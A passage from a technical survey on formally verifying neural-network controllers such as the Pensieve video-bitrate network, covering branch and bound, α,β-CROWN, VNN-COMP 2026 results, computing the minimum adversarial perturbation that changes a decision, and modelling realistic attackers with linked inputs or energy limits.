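- With h₂ on, the margin is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2. Its lowest value is 0.48 + 0.76 − 1.2 = 0.04.
- With h₂ off, the margin is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2. Its lowest value is 0.96 + 0.38 − 1.2 = 0.14.

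Both values are positive, so no permitted change alters the decision. The bound of 0.14 is still slightly loose because it comes from the input (0.48, 0.38), where throughput exceeds the buffer level and h₂ is therefore on. The exact minimum with h₂ off is 0.24.

In the worst case, branch and bound still examines every on-off pattern. It saves time when it can discard a case early, without splitting it further. If a query has 30 undetermined units and one side of the first split has a positive bound, the verifier rules out half of about a billion patterns with one calculation.

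The choice of which unit to split therefore matters. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the unit with the largest estimate. A more careful rule computes the actual bounds for a shortlist of candidates. When Wang and colleagues switched to this rule on one set of image-recognition queries, average time fell from 226 to 118 seconds. Some verifiers can split the range of an input instead of a hidden unit, which is practical when the network has few inputs.

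### What α,β-CROWN adds

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that builds on CROWN and branch and bound. The α in its name refers to the slope of the lower line. Zhang and colleagues set this slope by a fixed rule, 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, which keeps the line close to the ReLU. Their rule raised the certified distance by up to 26 per cent over an earlier method that used parallel upper and lower lines. α,β-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes for each query to make the final bound as high as possible. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false certificate.

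The toy controller's lowest margin does not involve α, but its highest margin does. At ε = 0.12, the lower line gives

m ≤ t₁ − αt₂ − 0.2 ≤ 0.86 − 0.1α

With α = 0 the limit is 0.86, and with α = 1 it is 0.76, which is the true maximum. In a deep network the best slope for one unit depends on the slopes of the others, so α,β-CROWN improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the bound. The same procedure can also tighten the limits l and u of the hidden units.

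The β refers to the split constraints. Ordinary CROWN replaces a split unit with the right formula but does not use the fact that the split also restricts the inputs. That is why it reported 0.14 instead of 0.24 for the toy case with h₂ off. In this case t₂ is never positive, so adding βt₂ with any β ≥ 0 can only reduce the margin and leaves a valid lower bound:

m ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 + β(x₁ − x₂)

With β = 0, the bound's lowest value over the permitted inputs is 0.14. With β = 1, the x₂ terms cancel and the bound becomes 3x₁ − 1.2, whose lowest value, 0.24, is exact. Wang and colleagues prove that if the limits on the hidden units are fixed, the best choice of α and β gives the same bound as a full linear program with the split constraints. If the verifier also tightens those limits, it can find a tighter bound than that program does.

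The β terms also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the verifier had split the toy controller's first unit and reached the case where both units are off. With every unit fixed, the margin formula is −0.2, and ordinary CROWN could not improve on it. But this case requires t₁ to be negative, and the lowest permitted value of t₁ is 0.34. Adding the term βt₁ changes the bound to −0.2 + 0.34β, which grows without limit as β increases, proving that the case is empty. Branch and bound is therefore complete with the β terms, while with ordinary CROWN it needs a separate linear-program solver to detect empty cases.

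Cutting planes tighten the bound without splitting. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real input satisfies but that excludes some of the impossible values a relaxation allows. In the toy controller at ε = 0.12, one such inequality is

h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.4x₂ − 0.228

The inequality holds at the four corners of the permitted square and, because a ReLU only bends upwards, everywhere between them. Using it in place of CROWN's upper line gives m ≥ x₁ + 1.4x₂ − 0.972. The lowest value of this bound is 0.04, so the one added inequality certifies the decision without a split. In a real network, the hard part is finding inequalities that help.

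Graphics processors (GPUs) make it practical to examine many cases. Computing the bounds consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process a large batch of cases at once, while linear-program solvers are hard to run this way. In the 2021 tests by Wang and colleagues, an older verifier based on linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per query, took 2,368 seconds on average, and reached the one-hour limit on 36 per cent of queries. Their own method examined about 208,000 cases in 118 seconds and timed out on 3 per cent. It could examine many more cases because it processed roughly 1,800 per second, while the older verifier processed fewer than one every two seconds.

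For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the query to a MILP solver, along with tight bounds on the hidden units. For small digit-recognition networks, Wang and colleagues instead used MILP to compute some of these bounds before branch and bound started, giving this step 80 per cent of the time budget. On a network with layers of 100 units, CROWN alone certified 16 per cent of 1,000 images, and the combined method certified 70 per cent. At most 84 per cent could have been certified, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack succeeded against them. Bound propagation alone can therefore be weak even on networks about as small as Pensieve.

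The developers have also added a technique that removes the parts of a case that the verifier has already proved safe, according to their description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when checking the stability of control systems.

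### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on the same queries, using rented hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 benchmarks (sets of related queries), each of which at least half of the participants had voted to include. A smaller track had six more.

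A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. It loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and gets nothing for a timeout or an unknown result. Finishing early earns no bonus. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and add up the benchmarks. These are the results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that the organisers use for comparison:

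| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries settled, of 3,373 | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

The smaller track had the same top three, and α,β-CROWN settled all 245 of its queries.

The penalty strongly affects the ranking. NeuralSAT correctly answered 963 of the 1,080 queries in a sentence-classification benchmark, but penalties for 86 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample reduced its score there to zero. Without them, it would have gained about 89 points, just enough to overtake PyRAT. A heavy penalty makes sense for tools meant to provide proof, because an operator who relies on a false certificate is worse off than one who knows a query timed out.

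α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, MILP and a GPU-based branch and bound, and it nearly matched a verifier with years of development behind it.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much the more advanced techniques contribute. SuperSimple only searches for a counterexample with an attack, then tries CROWN with fixed and optimized slopes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Attacks therefore find most of the violations, but proofs usually require splitting or other refinements. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, which may account for some of the difference.

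α,β-CROWN's lead has some caveats. Its team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks, and participants can tune their tools. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions. An engineer with a new controller may get worse results from the default settings.

### Results on controllers

Six benchmarks come close to the controllers in this field. The first five rows of the table are from the main track and the last is from the smaller one:

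| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys: database functions and video bit rates | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 |
| ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| LinearizeNN: steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cersyve: safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
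| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 |

NN4Sys is the most relevant benchmark. Five of its eleven networks choose video bit rates, as Pensieve does. Its queries check whether a network's prediction error stays within limits, or whether a larger input always gives a larger output. The complete result for α,β-CROWN is encouraging, but every query in this benchmark had a proof, so it did not test whether the tools can find violations in such networks. The proposers, who include the α,β-CROWN team, also adapted the original networks and properties for the competition.

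Verification has become much faster, as results on the ACAS Xu networks show. Reluplex ran for days on these networks in 2017, while the three leading tools later settled every query on them within a limit of about two minutes per query.

Verification tools can perform very differently even on tiny networks. The quadrotor benchmark's network has only 275 parameters, yet PyRAT settled 8 of the 80 queries while most tools settled none. A timeout from one tool is therefore weak evidence that no tool can settle the query, and it is worth trying another.

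### Size and type of network

The largest network in the main track is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as Pensieve. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. But it settled only 123 of 200 queries on two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each.

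Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of undetermined units and the looseness of the bounds matter more, and both depend on the perturbation set as well as the network. Transformers are also difficult to verify because they multiply computed values together and apply softmax inside the network, where a verifier cannot leave it out. The proposers also deliberately made the transformer queries harder by removing those that a basic CROWN-like method could easily prove.

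Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. No other tool produced a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full marks. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result needs independent confirmation before it counts as evidence that transformers of this size are easy to verify.

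Current tools handle many functions that early studies of network controllers had to avoid. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 queries on power-grid models that include sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. Kazak and colleagues had to retrain the congestion controller Custard without smooth activations, which would probably be unnecessary now. Networks whose weights or activations are limited to +1 and −1 remain difficult to verify. On a traffic-sign benchmark of such networks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, but no tool proved any of the other nine.

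None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a network controller based on a language model. The closest is the sentence-classification benchmark, where a language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into numbers and a small neural network classifies them. The verifiers check only the small network, which takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and found counterexamples for the other 662. Each proof shows that every point in a given region of the 30-dimensional input space gets the right label. If an attacker rewrites a sentence so that Sentence-BERT places it outside that region, the proof no longer applies. A controller that used a language model to read logs or operator requests would have the same gap if engineers verified only its final layers.

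## Finding the minimum attack power that changes a decision

The queries so far tested one attack power at a time. In the toy controller, no change within ε = 0.12 alters the decision, but this leaves open how much more power an attacker would need. The minimum attack power, ε*, marks the boundary. Below it no permitted change alters the decision, and above it some change does. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define it with one distance for all inputs. With a separate scale kᵢ for each input, the definition becomes

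ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some valid x has |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε·kᵢ for every i, and m(x) < 0 }

Here p is the measured input, m is the margin, and x is valid if it respects physical limits such as buffer capacity. The definition uses an infimum (the largest number that no member of the set falls below) because the margin may only reach zero at ε*, and a tie leaves the decision unchanged.

The scales kᵢ convert the attack power ε into the units of each input. If kᵢ is 60 seconds for the buffer and 6 Mbps for throughput, an ε of 0.1 lets an attacker change the buffer reading by up to 6 seconds and each throughput reading by up to 0.6 Mbps. A scale of zero fixes an input at its measured value, so the same definition covers an attacker who controls only some of the inputs.

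### Halving the range

A larger ε only adds inputs to the perturbation set, so a certificate at 0.12 covers every smaller attack power, and a counterexample at 0.2 still works at every larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues prove this formally. As ε rises from zero, the verifier's answer changes only once, at ε*, from certificate to counterexample.

Bisection finds that point by testing the middle of the remaining range. A certificate raises the lower limit on ε*, and a counterexample reduces the upper limit. If each scale is the full width of an input's range, ε = 1 already permits every possible value, so the search can start with the range from 0 to 1. Ten queries then reduce its width to 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. For the toy controller, with a measured throughput of 0.6, a buffer level of 0.5 and both scales equal to 1, the search goes as follows:

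| Query | ε tested | Answer | Remaining range for ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | counterexample | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | counterexample | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | certificate | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | counterexample | 0.125 to 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.1563 | counterexample | 0.125 to 0.1563 |
| 6 | 0.1406 | counterexample | 0.125 to 0.1406 |
| 7 | 0.1328 | certificate | 0.1328 to 0.1406 |
| 8 | 0.1367 | counterexample | 0.1328 to 0.1367 |
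| 9 | 0.1348 | counterexample | 0.1328 to 0.1348 |
| 10 | 0.1338 | counterexample | 0.1328 to 0.1338 |

The search can go faster if it uses the counterexample's values and not just the fact that a counterexample exists. Suppose the first query, at ε = 0.5, returns a throughput of 0.4 and a buffer level of 0.35, where the margin is −0.1. The larger of the two changes from the original input is 0.2, so the upper limit on the minimum ε drops to 0.2 instead of 0.5. The search procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues includes this step.

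Successive queries also repeat much of the same work. Elsaleh and colleagues had Marabou record every combination of on-off states that it proved impossible. A combination that is impossible at one attack power is also impossible at any smaller one, so later queries at smaller powers can skip it. In the toy search, the fourth query can show that the first hidden unit is always on, because the unit's sum never falls below 0.7 − 3 × 0.1875 ≈ 0.14. The six remaining queries all use a smaller ε, so they can skip the cases where that unit is off. On a digit-recognition network, this reuse reduced the average time for a complete search from 316 to 234 seconds.

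### Making ε the objective

An MILP solver can also find ε* in one run. The attack power becomes a variable, and the solver minimizes it subject to three sets of constraints: the encoded network, the requirement that some other action scores at least as high as the current one, and

pᵢ − ε·kᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + ε·kᵢ for every input i

These limits stay linear because pᵢ and kᵢ are constants. In the toy controller, each on-off pattern has its own smallest ε:

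| First unit | Second unit | Smallest ε with a margin of zero or less | Throughput and buffer level |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.133 | 0.467 and 0.367 |
| on | off | 0.200 | 0.400 and 0.400 |
| off | on | 0.233 | 0.367 and 0.267 |
| off | off | 0.267 | 0.333 and 0.333 |

The smallest of the four is ε* = 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The solver also returns the input that changes the decision at ε*, which researchers who study image classifiers call a minimally distorted adversarial example.

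*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this formulation in its verifier, MIPVerify. The paper reports that MIPVerify found minimum distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, and mentions bisection as the alternative for solvers that can only check a fixed ε.

The drawback of the single program is that ε is a variable, so the solver has to allow for the inputs' whole range. This loosens the limits on the hidden units and leaves more ReLUs undetermined. Another experiment by Tjeng and colleagues indicates how much loose limits can slow the solver. They ran the same check on a digit classifier, at a fixed ε of 0.1, with two sets of limits. With limits computed for the perturbation set alone, the solver needed 0.08 seconds per image and examined about two cases. With limits computed for all possible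 images, it needed 56 seconds and examined about 650 cases.

*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports the same difficulty when distance is measured as the sum of the changes to all pixels. Minimizing this distance was considerably harder than finding the worst input within a fixed distance, and was manageable only for the smaller digit networks.

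Bisection avoids this problem because each query has a fixed perturbation set, and it works with any verifier, including the fast GPU-based ones. The single program gives a more precise answer and does not need to restart for each ε. Neither method is better for every network, but an engineer who wants to use α,β-CROWN or a similar tool will find bisection easier to set up.

### Starting from an attack

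An attack can give an upper bound on ε* with little computation, and a bound-propagation method can give a lower bound. In the toy controller, the margin rises with both inputs, so an obvious attack is to reduce both. Reducing each by 0.14 gives a margin of −0.02, which proves that ε* is at most 0.14. CROWN certifies every ε below 0.1125. Five exact queries, instead of ten, then narrow the remaining range from 0.0275 to below 0.001.

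*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how close attacks come to the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. The network was a digit classifier with only 72 hidden units. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, an iterative attack searched for a nearby image that the network would classify as that digit. The distance to that image was the upper limit on the smallest change, and zero was the lower limit. A binary search using Reluplex then halved the range until it was narrower than 0.001.

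For the searches that finished, the attack's distances were within about 12 per cent of the minimum on average. But in many instances the minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the attack's result, because the attack follows the steepest direction and can settle on an input that is only locally the closest. An engineer who takes an attack's result as ε* may therefore considerably overstate the controller's resilience.

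Carlini and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the network on adversarial images. Across 35 searches that finished for both the ordinary and the defended network, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No attack can succeed below the minimum distance, so the increase shows that the defence made the network more robust to all attacks, on average for the images tested, and not just to one particular attack.

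*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines an attack with the single-program method in a tool named Agrify. The attack first finds a counterexample at some distance ε̂. The closest counterexample cannot be further away than that, so Agrify computes the limits on the hidden units only for inputs within ε̂, which removes much of the looseness that makes the single program slow. An MILP solver then minimizes the distance.

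On about 100 digit images, Agrify took 203 seconds for a network with 48 ReLUs, while MIPVerify took 1,452. For a network with 500 ReLUs trained to resist attacks, Agrify took 1,028 seconds and MIPVerify took 36,495. The largest speedup between completed runs in Zhu and colleagues' results is about 36 times, although they claim speedups of up to 69 times over other tools. A third tool, Venus, was faster than Agrify on the three other digit networks, but it only checked whether a counterexample existed within a fixed distance, not which one was closest.

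By default, Agrify checks only whether the class with the second-highest score at the original input can outscore the top class. This may miss the closest counterexample, because a class with a lower original score can outscore the top class under a smaller perturbation. To find ε* for a Pensieve decision, an engineer would have to run the search for each of the five other bit rates and keep the smallest result.

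### What a timeout leaves

A timeout shows neither that the decision is stable nor that it can change, so it moves neither limit. If a verifier certifies the toy controller at 0.11, finds a counterexample at 0.15 and times out at everything in between, the result is

0.11 ≤ ε* ≤ 0.15

The verifier guarantees that no attack up to the lower limit changes the decision, and a known attack succeeds at the upper limit. A search script that counted timeouts as certificates would report a value close to 0.15, although attacks succeed from 0.134 upwards. Counting timeouts as counterexamples would give a value near 0.11, which is a safe guarantee but understates the controller's robustness.

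Timeouts are common near ε*, where the lowest margin is almost zero and the verifier needs very tight bounds. Well below ε*, even loose bounds are enough to show that the margin is positive, and well above it an attack quickly finds a counterexample. Bisection concentrates its queries near ε*. If the query at the midpoint times out, the procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues tries the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range, then an eighth and seven eighths, where an answer is more likely.

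Most of the searches still failed to reach the target precision of 0.001. Of 1,000 digit images, 160 had a complete result within the time limit when each query started from scratch, and 185 did when queries reused information from earlier ones. Computing ε* to three decimal places is slow for a network with hundreds of input pixels.

In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 798 queries on three digit-classification networks with a limit of one hour each, and 474 timed out. They deliberately placed many queries near the point where the answer changes. Their general-purpose MILP solver also had no attack to help it find counterexamples, so a leading verifier would probably do better. They then restarted the solver from the search tree and extra inequalities of a query it had already solved, sometimes for another image or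 network, and this settled 300 of the 474 timeouts.

The benefit depended on the type of answer. For pairs of certified queries on one network that differed only in ε, average time fell from 538 to 16 seconds, but for pairs with counterexamples, it rose from 142 to 731 seconds. The direction of the search also matters because bounds and inequalities that hold for a small perturbation set may be wrong for a larger one, as Bosman and colleagues point out. A solver that reuses them when ε increases must recheck them, or its certificates may be false.

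Timeouts also distort averages. When a search by Carlini and colleagues timed out, they recorded the smallest upper limit it had reached. On their ordinary network, 38 of 90 searches finished. The average distance was 0.038 for those 38 and 0.061 for all 90. The searches that finished were probably those with the closest counterexamples, so averaging only those would make the network look too fragile. Averaging all 90 can make it look too robust, because the recorded upper limits may lie well above the true minimum.

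An operator who already knows how noisy the measurements are can run one query at that noise level instead of finding ε*. This is easier than settling a long series of queries near the boundary. Tjeng and colleagues settled the query for every image in a digit test set at ε = 0.1, finding counterexamples for 4.38 per cent and certifying the rest. Their network was trained to be robust, which made the queries easier to settle.

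### How the scales determine the answer

The toy controller shows how much ε* depends on the scales. The network and the measured input are the same in every row:

| Inputs the attacker can change | Scale for throughput | Scale for buffer | ε* | Where the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.133 | throughput 0.467, buffer 0.367 |
| Buffer only | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | throughput 0.6, buffer 0.3 |
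| Throughput only | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | throughput 0.35, buffer 0.5 |
| Both, with half the power over the buffer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.200 | throughput 0.4, buffer 0.4 |

With both scales at 1, a perturbation of size ε reduces the margin by 3ε, of which ε comes from throughput and 2ε from the buffer. The margin of 0.4 therefore reaches zero at ε* = 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133. If the attacker can perturb the buffer only half as much, the reduction is 2ε and ε* rises to 0.2.

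Changing a scale can even change which input the decision is more sensitive to. With equal scales, the decision is more sensitive to the buffer, since an attacker needs a power of 0.2 to change it by perturbing the buffer alone and 0.25 by perturbing throughput alone. If the buffer's scale is 0.5, the attacker needs 0.4 for the buffer alone, so the decision is more sensitive to throughput, even though the controller is the same. A statement such as "the decision is most sensitive to the buffer" is therefore meaningful only if the scales are given, and two published values of ε* are comparable only if they use the same scales.

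The throughput result also shows that the slope of the margin at the measured input is a poor substitute for a search. At a throughput of 0.6, the margin falls by 0.1 for each 0.1 reduction in throughput, so extrapolating from that slope gives a required attack power of 0.4. But the second hidden unit turns off once throughput drops to 0.5, and the margin then falls twice as fast, so a power of 0.25 is enough.

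### Two Pensieve decisions

Dethise and colleagues used repeated queries to find ε* for two Pensieve decisions, with a precision of 0.001. The first is based on a made-up history in which throughput is constant and the buffer is at its average level in the test data, so an engineer knows what the controller ought to do. The second is based on a real input from the test data at which Pensieve gives several bit rates a high probability. Each scale kᵢ is the width of the input's possible range, so ε is the fraction of its range by which an input can move.

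They repeated the search for attackers who control different groups of inputs. The times cover the whole search, including all calls to the solver:

| Inputs the attacker controls | ε*, case 1 | ε*, case 2 | Time, case 1 | Time, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.081 | 0.042 | 21 s | 16 s |
| All throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 | 551 s | 32 s |
| All throughputs | 0.288 | 0.085 | 135 s | 73 s |
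| Latest throughput and download time | 0.342 | 0.104 | 163 s | 85 s |
| Buffer, chunk sizes and chunks left | 0.329 | 0.135 | 93 s | 52 s |
| Buffer | 0.335 | 0.140 | 114 s | 73 s |
| Previous bit rate | 0.331 | 0.056 | 47 s | 22 s |

An attacker who controls every input can change the first decision by moving each input by about 8 per cent of its range, and the second by moving each by about 4 per cent. An attacker who controls only the buffer reading must move it by 34 per cent to change the first decision and 14 per cent to change the second, or about 20 and 8 seconds in a player whose buffer can hold 60 seconds of video. Also controlling the chunk sizes and the number of chunks left helps this attacker very little. In the first case, controlling the download times as well as the throughputs reduces ε* from 0.288 to 0.200.

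Dethise and colleagues suggest that a large ε* means the controller is confident in its decision, and that a small one means slight changes to the input can overturn it. This is reasonable for these two cases, but they chose the second because the controller was undecided, so the lower ε* values there are unsurprising. Two inputs cannot show how resilient Pensieve usually is; that would require computing ε* for a large sample of inputs from real sessions.

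The paper states that its conclusions hold only if the attacker's control over each input is roughly proportional to that input's range. This is a strong assumption for throughput, which has no natural maximum. An attack power of 0.2 is a change of 1.2 Mbps if the assumed range is 6 Mbps, but 20 Mbps if the range is 100 Mbps. The paper does not list the ranges, so readers cannot convert its throughput results into Mbps.

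The search over all 25 inputs was the fastest in both cases, probably because ε* is smallest there. The hardest queries are those just below ε*, and a small perturbation set leaves fewer ReLUs undetermined. The slowest search, at 551 seconds, combined 16 free inputs with a fairly large ε* of 0.2. All the searches finished within ten minutes, far sooner than most of the searches on digit images, although those used other solvers and networks with many more inputs.

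The reported attack powers for the previous bit rate don't match the changes in the input. Dethise and colleagues explain that this input can take only six values, and that the attacker has to change it from 1850 to 300 kbps in the first case and from 1850 to 1200 kbps in the second. Divided by the full range of 4000 kbps, these changes of 1550 and 650 kbps give attack powers of 0.388 and 0.163, but the reported values are 0.331 and 0.056. No other single scale fits either, because the first change is 2.4 times as large as the second, while the first reported power is 5.9 times the second.

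One possible explanation is that the search treated the previous bit rate as continuous. With a scale of 4000 kbps, the reported powers reduce it from 1850 kbps to 526 and 1626 kbps. The next available bit rates below these values are 300 and 1200 kbps, the same ones Dethise and colleagues name. The paper does not confirm this explanation. If it is correct, the reported values are too low for a real player, but they are still safe lower bounds because the search covered every input the player could produce, as well as some it could not. The same could be true of the results for all inputs, because neither 0.081 nor 0.042 is enough to reach another available bit rate from 1850 kbps.

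### Missing inputs

Sometimes a measurement is lost or completely wrong. Dethise and colleagues model this by allowing the affected inputs to take any value in their range while the others keep their measured values. This is the same as an attacker with ε = 1 over some inputs and no power over the rest, so it takes one query instead of a search. They ran these queries for the same two decisions:

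| Missing input | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All throughputs | can change | can change |
| One throughput | cannot change | can change |
| All download times | no answer within an hour | can change |
| Four most recent download times | cannot change | can change |
| Chunk sizes | cannot change | cannot change |
| Previous bit rate | can change | can change |

Every query that finished took between 7 and 13 seconds. These queries cover any value that could replace a lost measurement. If a player always substitutes a known default, such as zero or the last valid reading, running the network once on that input shows whether the decision changes.

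Stability against changes in chunk size may not be desirable. Dethise and colleagues point out that neither decision would change even if the next chunk were as large at 750 kbps as at 4300 kbps. The player would then wait just as long for the poorer picture, so a good controller might well choose differently. The proof that wrong chunk sizes can do no harm in these two cases also shows that correct ones have no influence on the choice.

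Changing two inputs together can change a decision even when changing either one alone cannot. In the first case, no value of one throughput measurement changes the decision, and neither does any combination of the four most recent download times. But an attacker who controls both the latest throughput and the latest download time can change it with a power of 0.342. The single throughput in the missing-input query was probably also the latest one. If so, the attacker needs to control both inputs, and checking each one separately would have missed the problem.

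## Who can perturb the inputs of a networked system

The attack powers found for Pensieve are based on an attacker who can change each input independently, by up to a fixed share of its range. Few real attackers can do this. Someone who slows a video download changes the measured throughput and the download time together, but cannot change the player's record of the bit rate it last requested. A proof is of little use until an engineer has worked out which inputs a particular attacker or noise source could produce.

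Dreossi and colleagues define an adversarial input as one that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, lies within a given distance of the original, and produces the behaviour the attacker wants. The queries so far used the box pᵢ ± ε·kᵢ to set the distance and physical limits on single inputs to define the admissible set. The admissible set is harder to specify, because it must include everything the attacker can physically do and, ideally, nothing more. The attacker's knowledge matters less, because a certificate holds even against someone who knows all the network's parameters.

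### Linked inputs in video streaming

Suppose a video player downloads a chunk of 7.4 megabits (four seconds of video at 1850 kbps) in 2 seconds, for a measured throughput of 3.7 Mbps. Other traffic on the path could have made the download take anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 seconds, which would put the throughput between 3.08 and 4.63 Mbps.

A box built from these two ranges includes inputs that cannot occur. The chunk was 7.4 megabits, but the box includes a download of 1.6 seconds at 3.08 Mbps, which would be only 4.9 megabits, and one of 2.4 seconds at 4.63 Mbps, which would be 11.1 megabits. The possible inputs form a curve between two opposite corners of the box.

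A certificate for the whole box is still valid, since the curve lies inside it. The minimum attack power, however, may come out too low, because the solver can change the decision with an input that no download could produce. The toy controller gives an idea of the size of this error. Suppose a slow download always reduces the buffer reading by half as much as the throughput reading:

x₂ − 0.5 = (x₁ − 0.6)/2

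The box search found an ε* of 0.133, at a throughput of 0.467 and a buffer level of 0.367. The attacker cannot produce that input because it reduces both readings equally, which violates the constraint. With the constraint added, the margin first reaches zero when both readings are 0.4, and ε* rises to 0.2, so the box search understated the controller's resilience by a third.

A box can also be too small, which is more dangerous. A slow download changes the throughput and the download time and leaves less video in the buffer. For an attacker who slows downloads, the safe figure in the first Pensieve case is therefore the 0.081 for all inputs, not the 0.288 for throughput alone. Independent ranges suit an attacker who can rewrite the player's stored measurements, or separate sensors with unrelated errors.

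Some links between inputs are linear, so a MILP can include them exactly. For example, a chunk is normally larger at a higher bit rate, which gives

size₁ ≤ size₂ ≤ … ≤ size₆

Requiring strict inequalities or a minimum gap between neighbouring sizes excludes the case Dethise and colleagues discuss, in which the next chunk is as large at 750 kbps as at 4300 kbps.

The relation size = throughput × time is harder to encode because, for a fixed chunk size, it is a curve, and linear constraints can't allow every point on the curve without also allowing points off it. If two points satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does every point on the line between them. For example, a chunk of about 7.4 megabits could download in 1.6 seconds at 4.63 Mbps or in 2.4 seconds at 3.08 Mbps. Linear constraints that allow both also allow the midpoint, 2 seconds at 3.85 Mbps, which would need a chunk of 7.7 megabits.

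Linear constraints can still come close. If the chunk has a known size s and the download time T lies between a and b, the throughput c satisfies

s(2t − T)/t² ≤ c ≤ s(a + b − T)/(ab)

for any chosen time t in that range. The left side is the tangent to the curve c = s/T at t, and the right side is the straight line between the curve's two ends. The curve bends upwards, so it stays between them. In the example, with t = 2, the constraints are

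1.85(4 − T) ≤ c ≤ 1.93(4 − T)

and the band between them covers about a tenth of the box. If the size is uncertain, the smallest possible size goes on the left and the largest on the right. Splitting the range of download times makes the band narrower but adds cases. Some solvers, including Gurobi, also accept products of variables directly, though such problems are generally harder to solve.

An engineer can check any remaining counterexample by multiplying each throughput by its download time and comparing the product with the chunk's size. If the two differ, the counterexample is impossible. Ruling it out does not certify the decision, because the set may contain another counterexample that a real download could produce.

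### Radio receivers and signal energy

An attacker who interferes with a radio link adds a signal to the one that reaches the receiver, and the limit on this attacker is energy. Changing each received value by δᵢ takes energy proportional to Σδᵢ², so a fixed budget allows any change with

Σδᵢ² ≤ r²

This set is a ball in the L2 norm, which measures straight-line distance. The attacker can change one value by r or many values by smaller amounts, but cannot change every value by r at once. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) notes that a box can enclose such a ball, so a verifier built for boxes still gives valid certificates. However, the box is a very loose approximation when there are many values. With 64 values, a corner of the box has 64 times the permitted energy, or 18 decibels more.

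Bound propagation can avoid this cost. Its final step minimizes a linear formula a·x + c over the perturbation set. For a ball around p, the minimum is

a·p + c − r√(Σaᵢ²)

which is one case of a general formula that Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give for different norms. In the toy controller, the margin near the measured input is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2, so a change of length r reduces it by at most 2.24r. The decision holds up to r = 0.179. Enclosing the ball in a box would certify it only up to 0.133.

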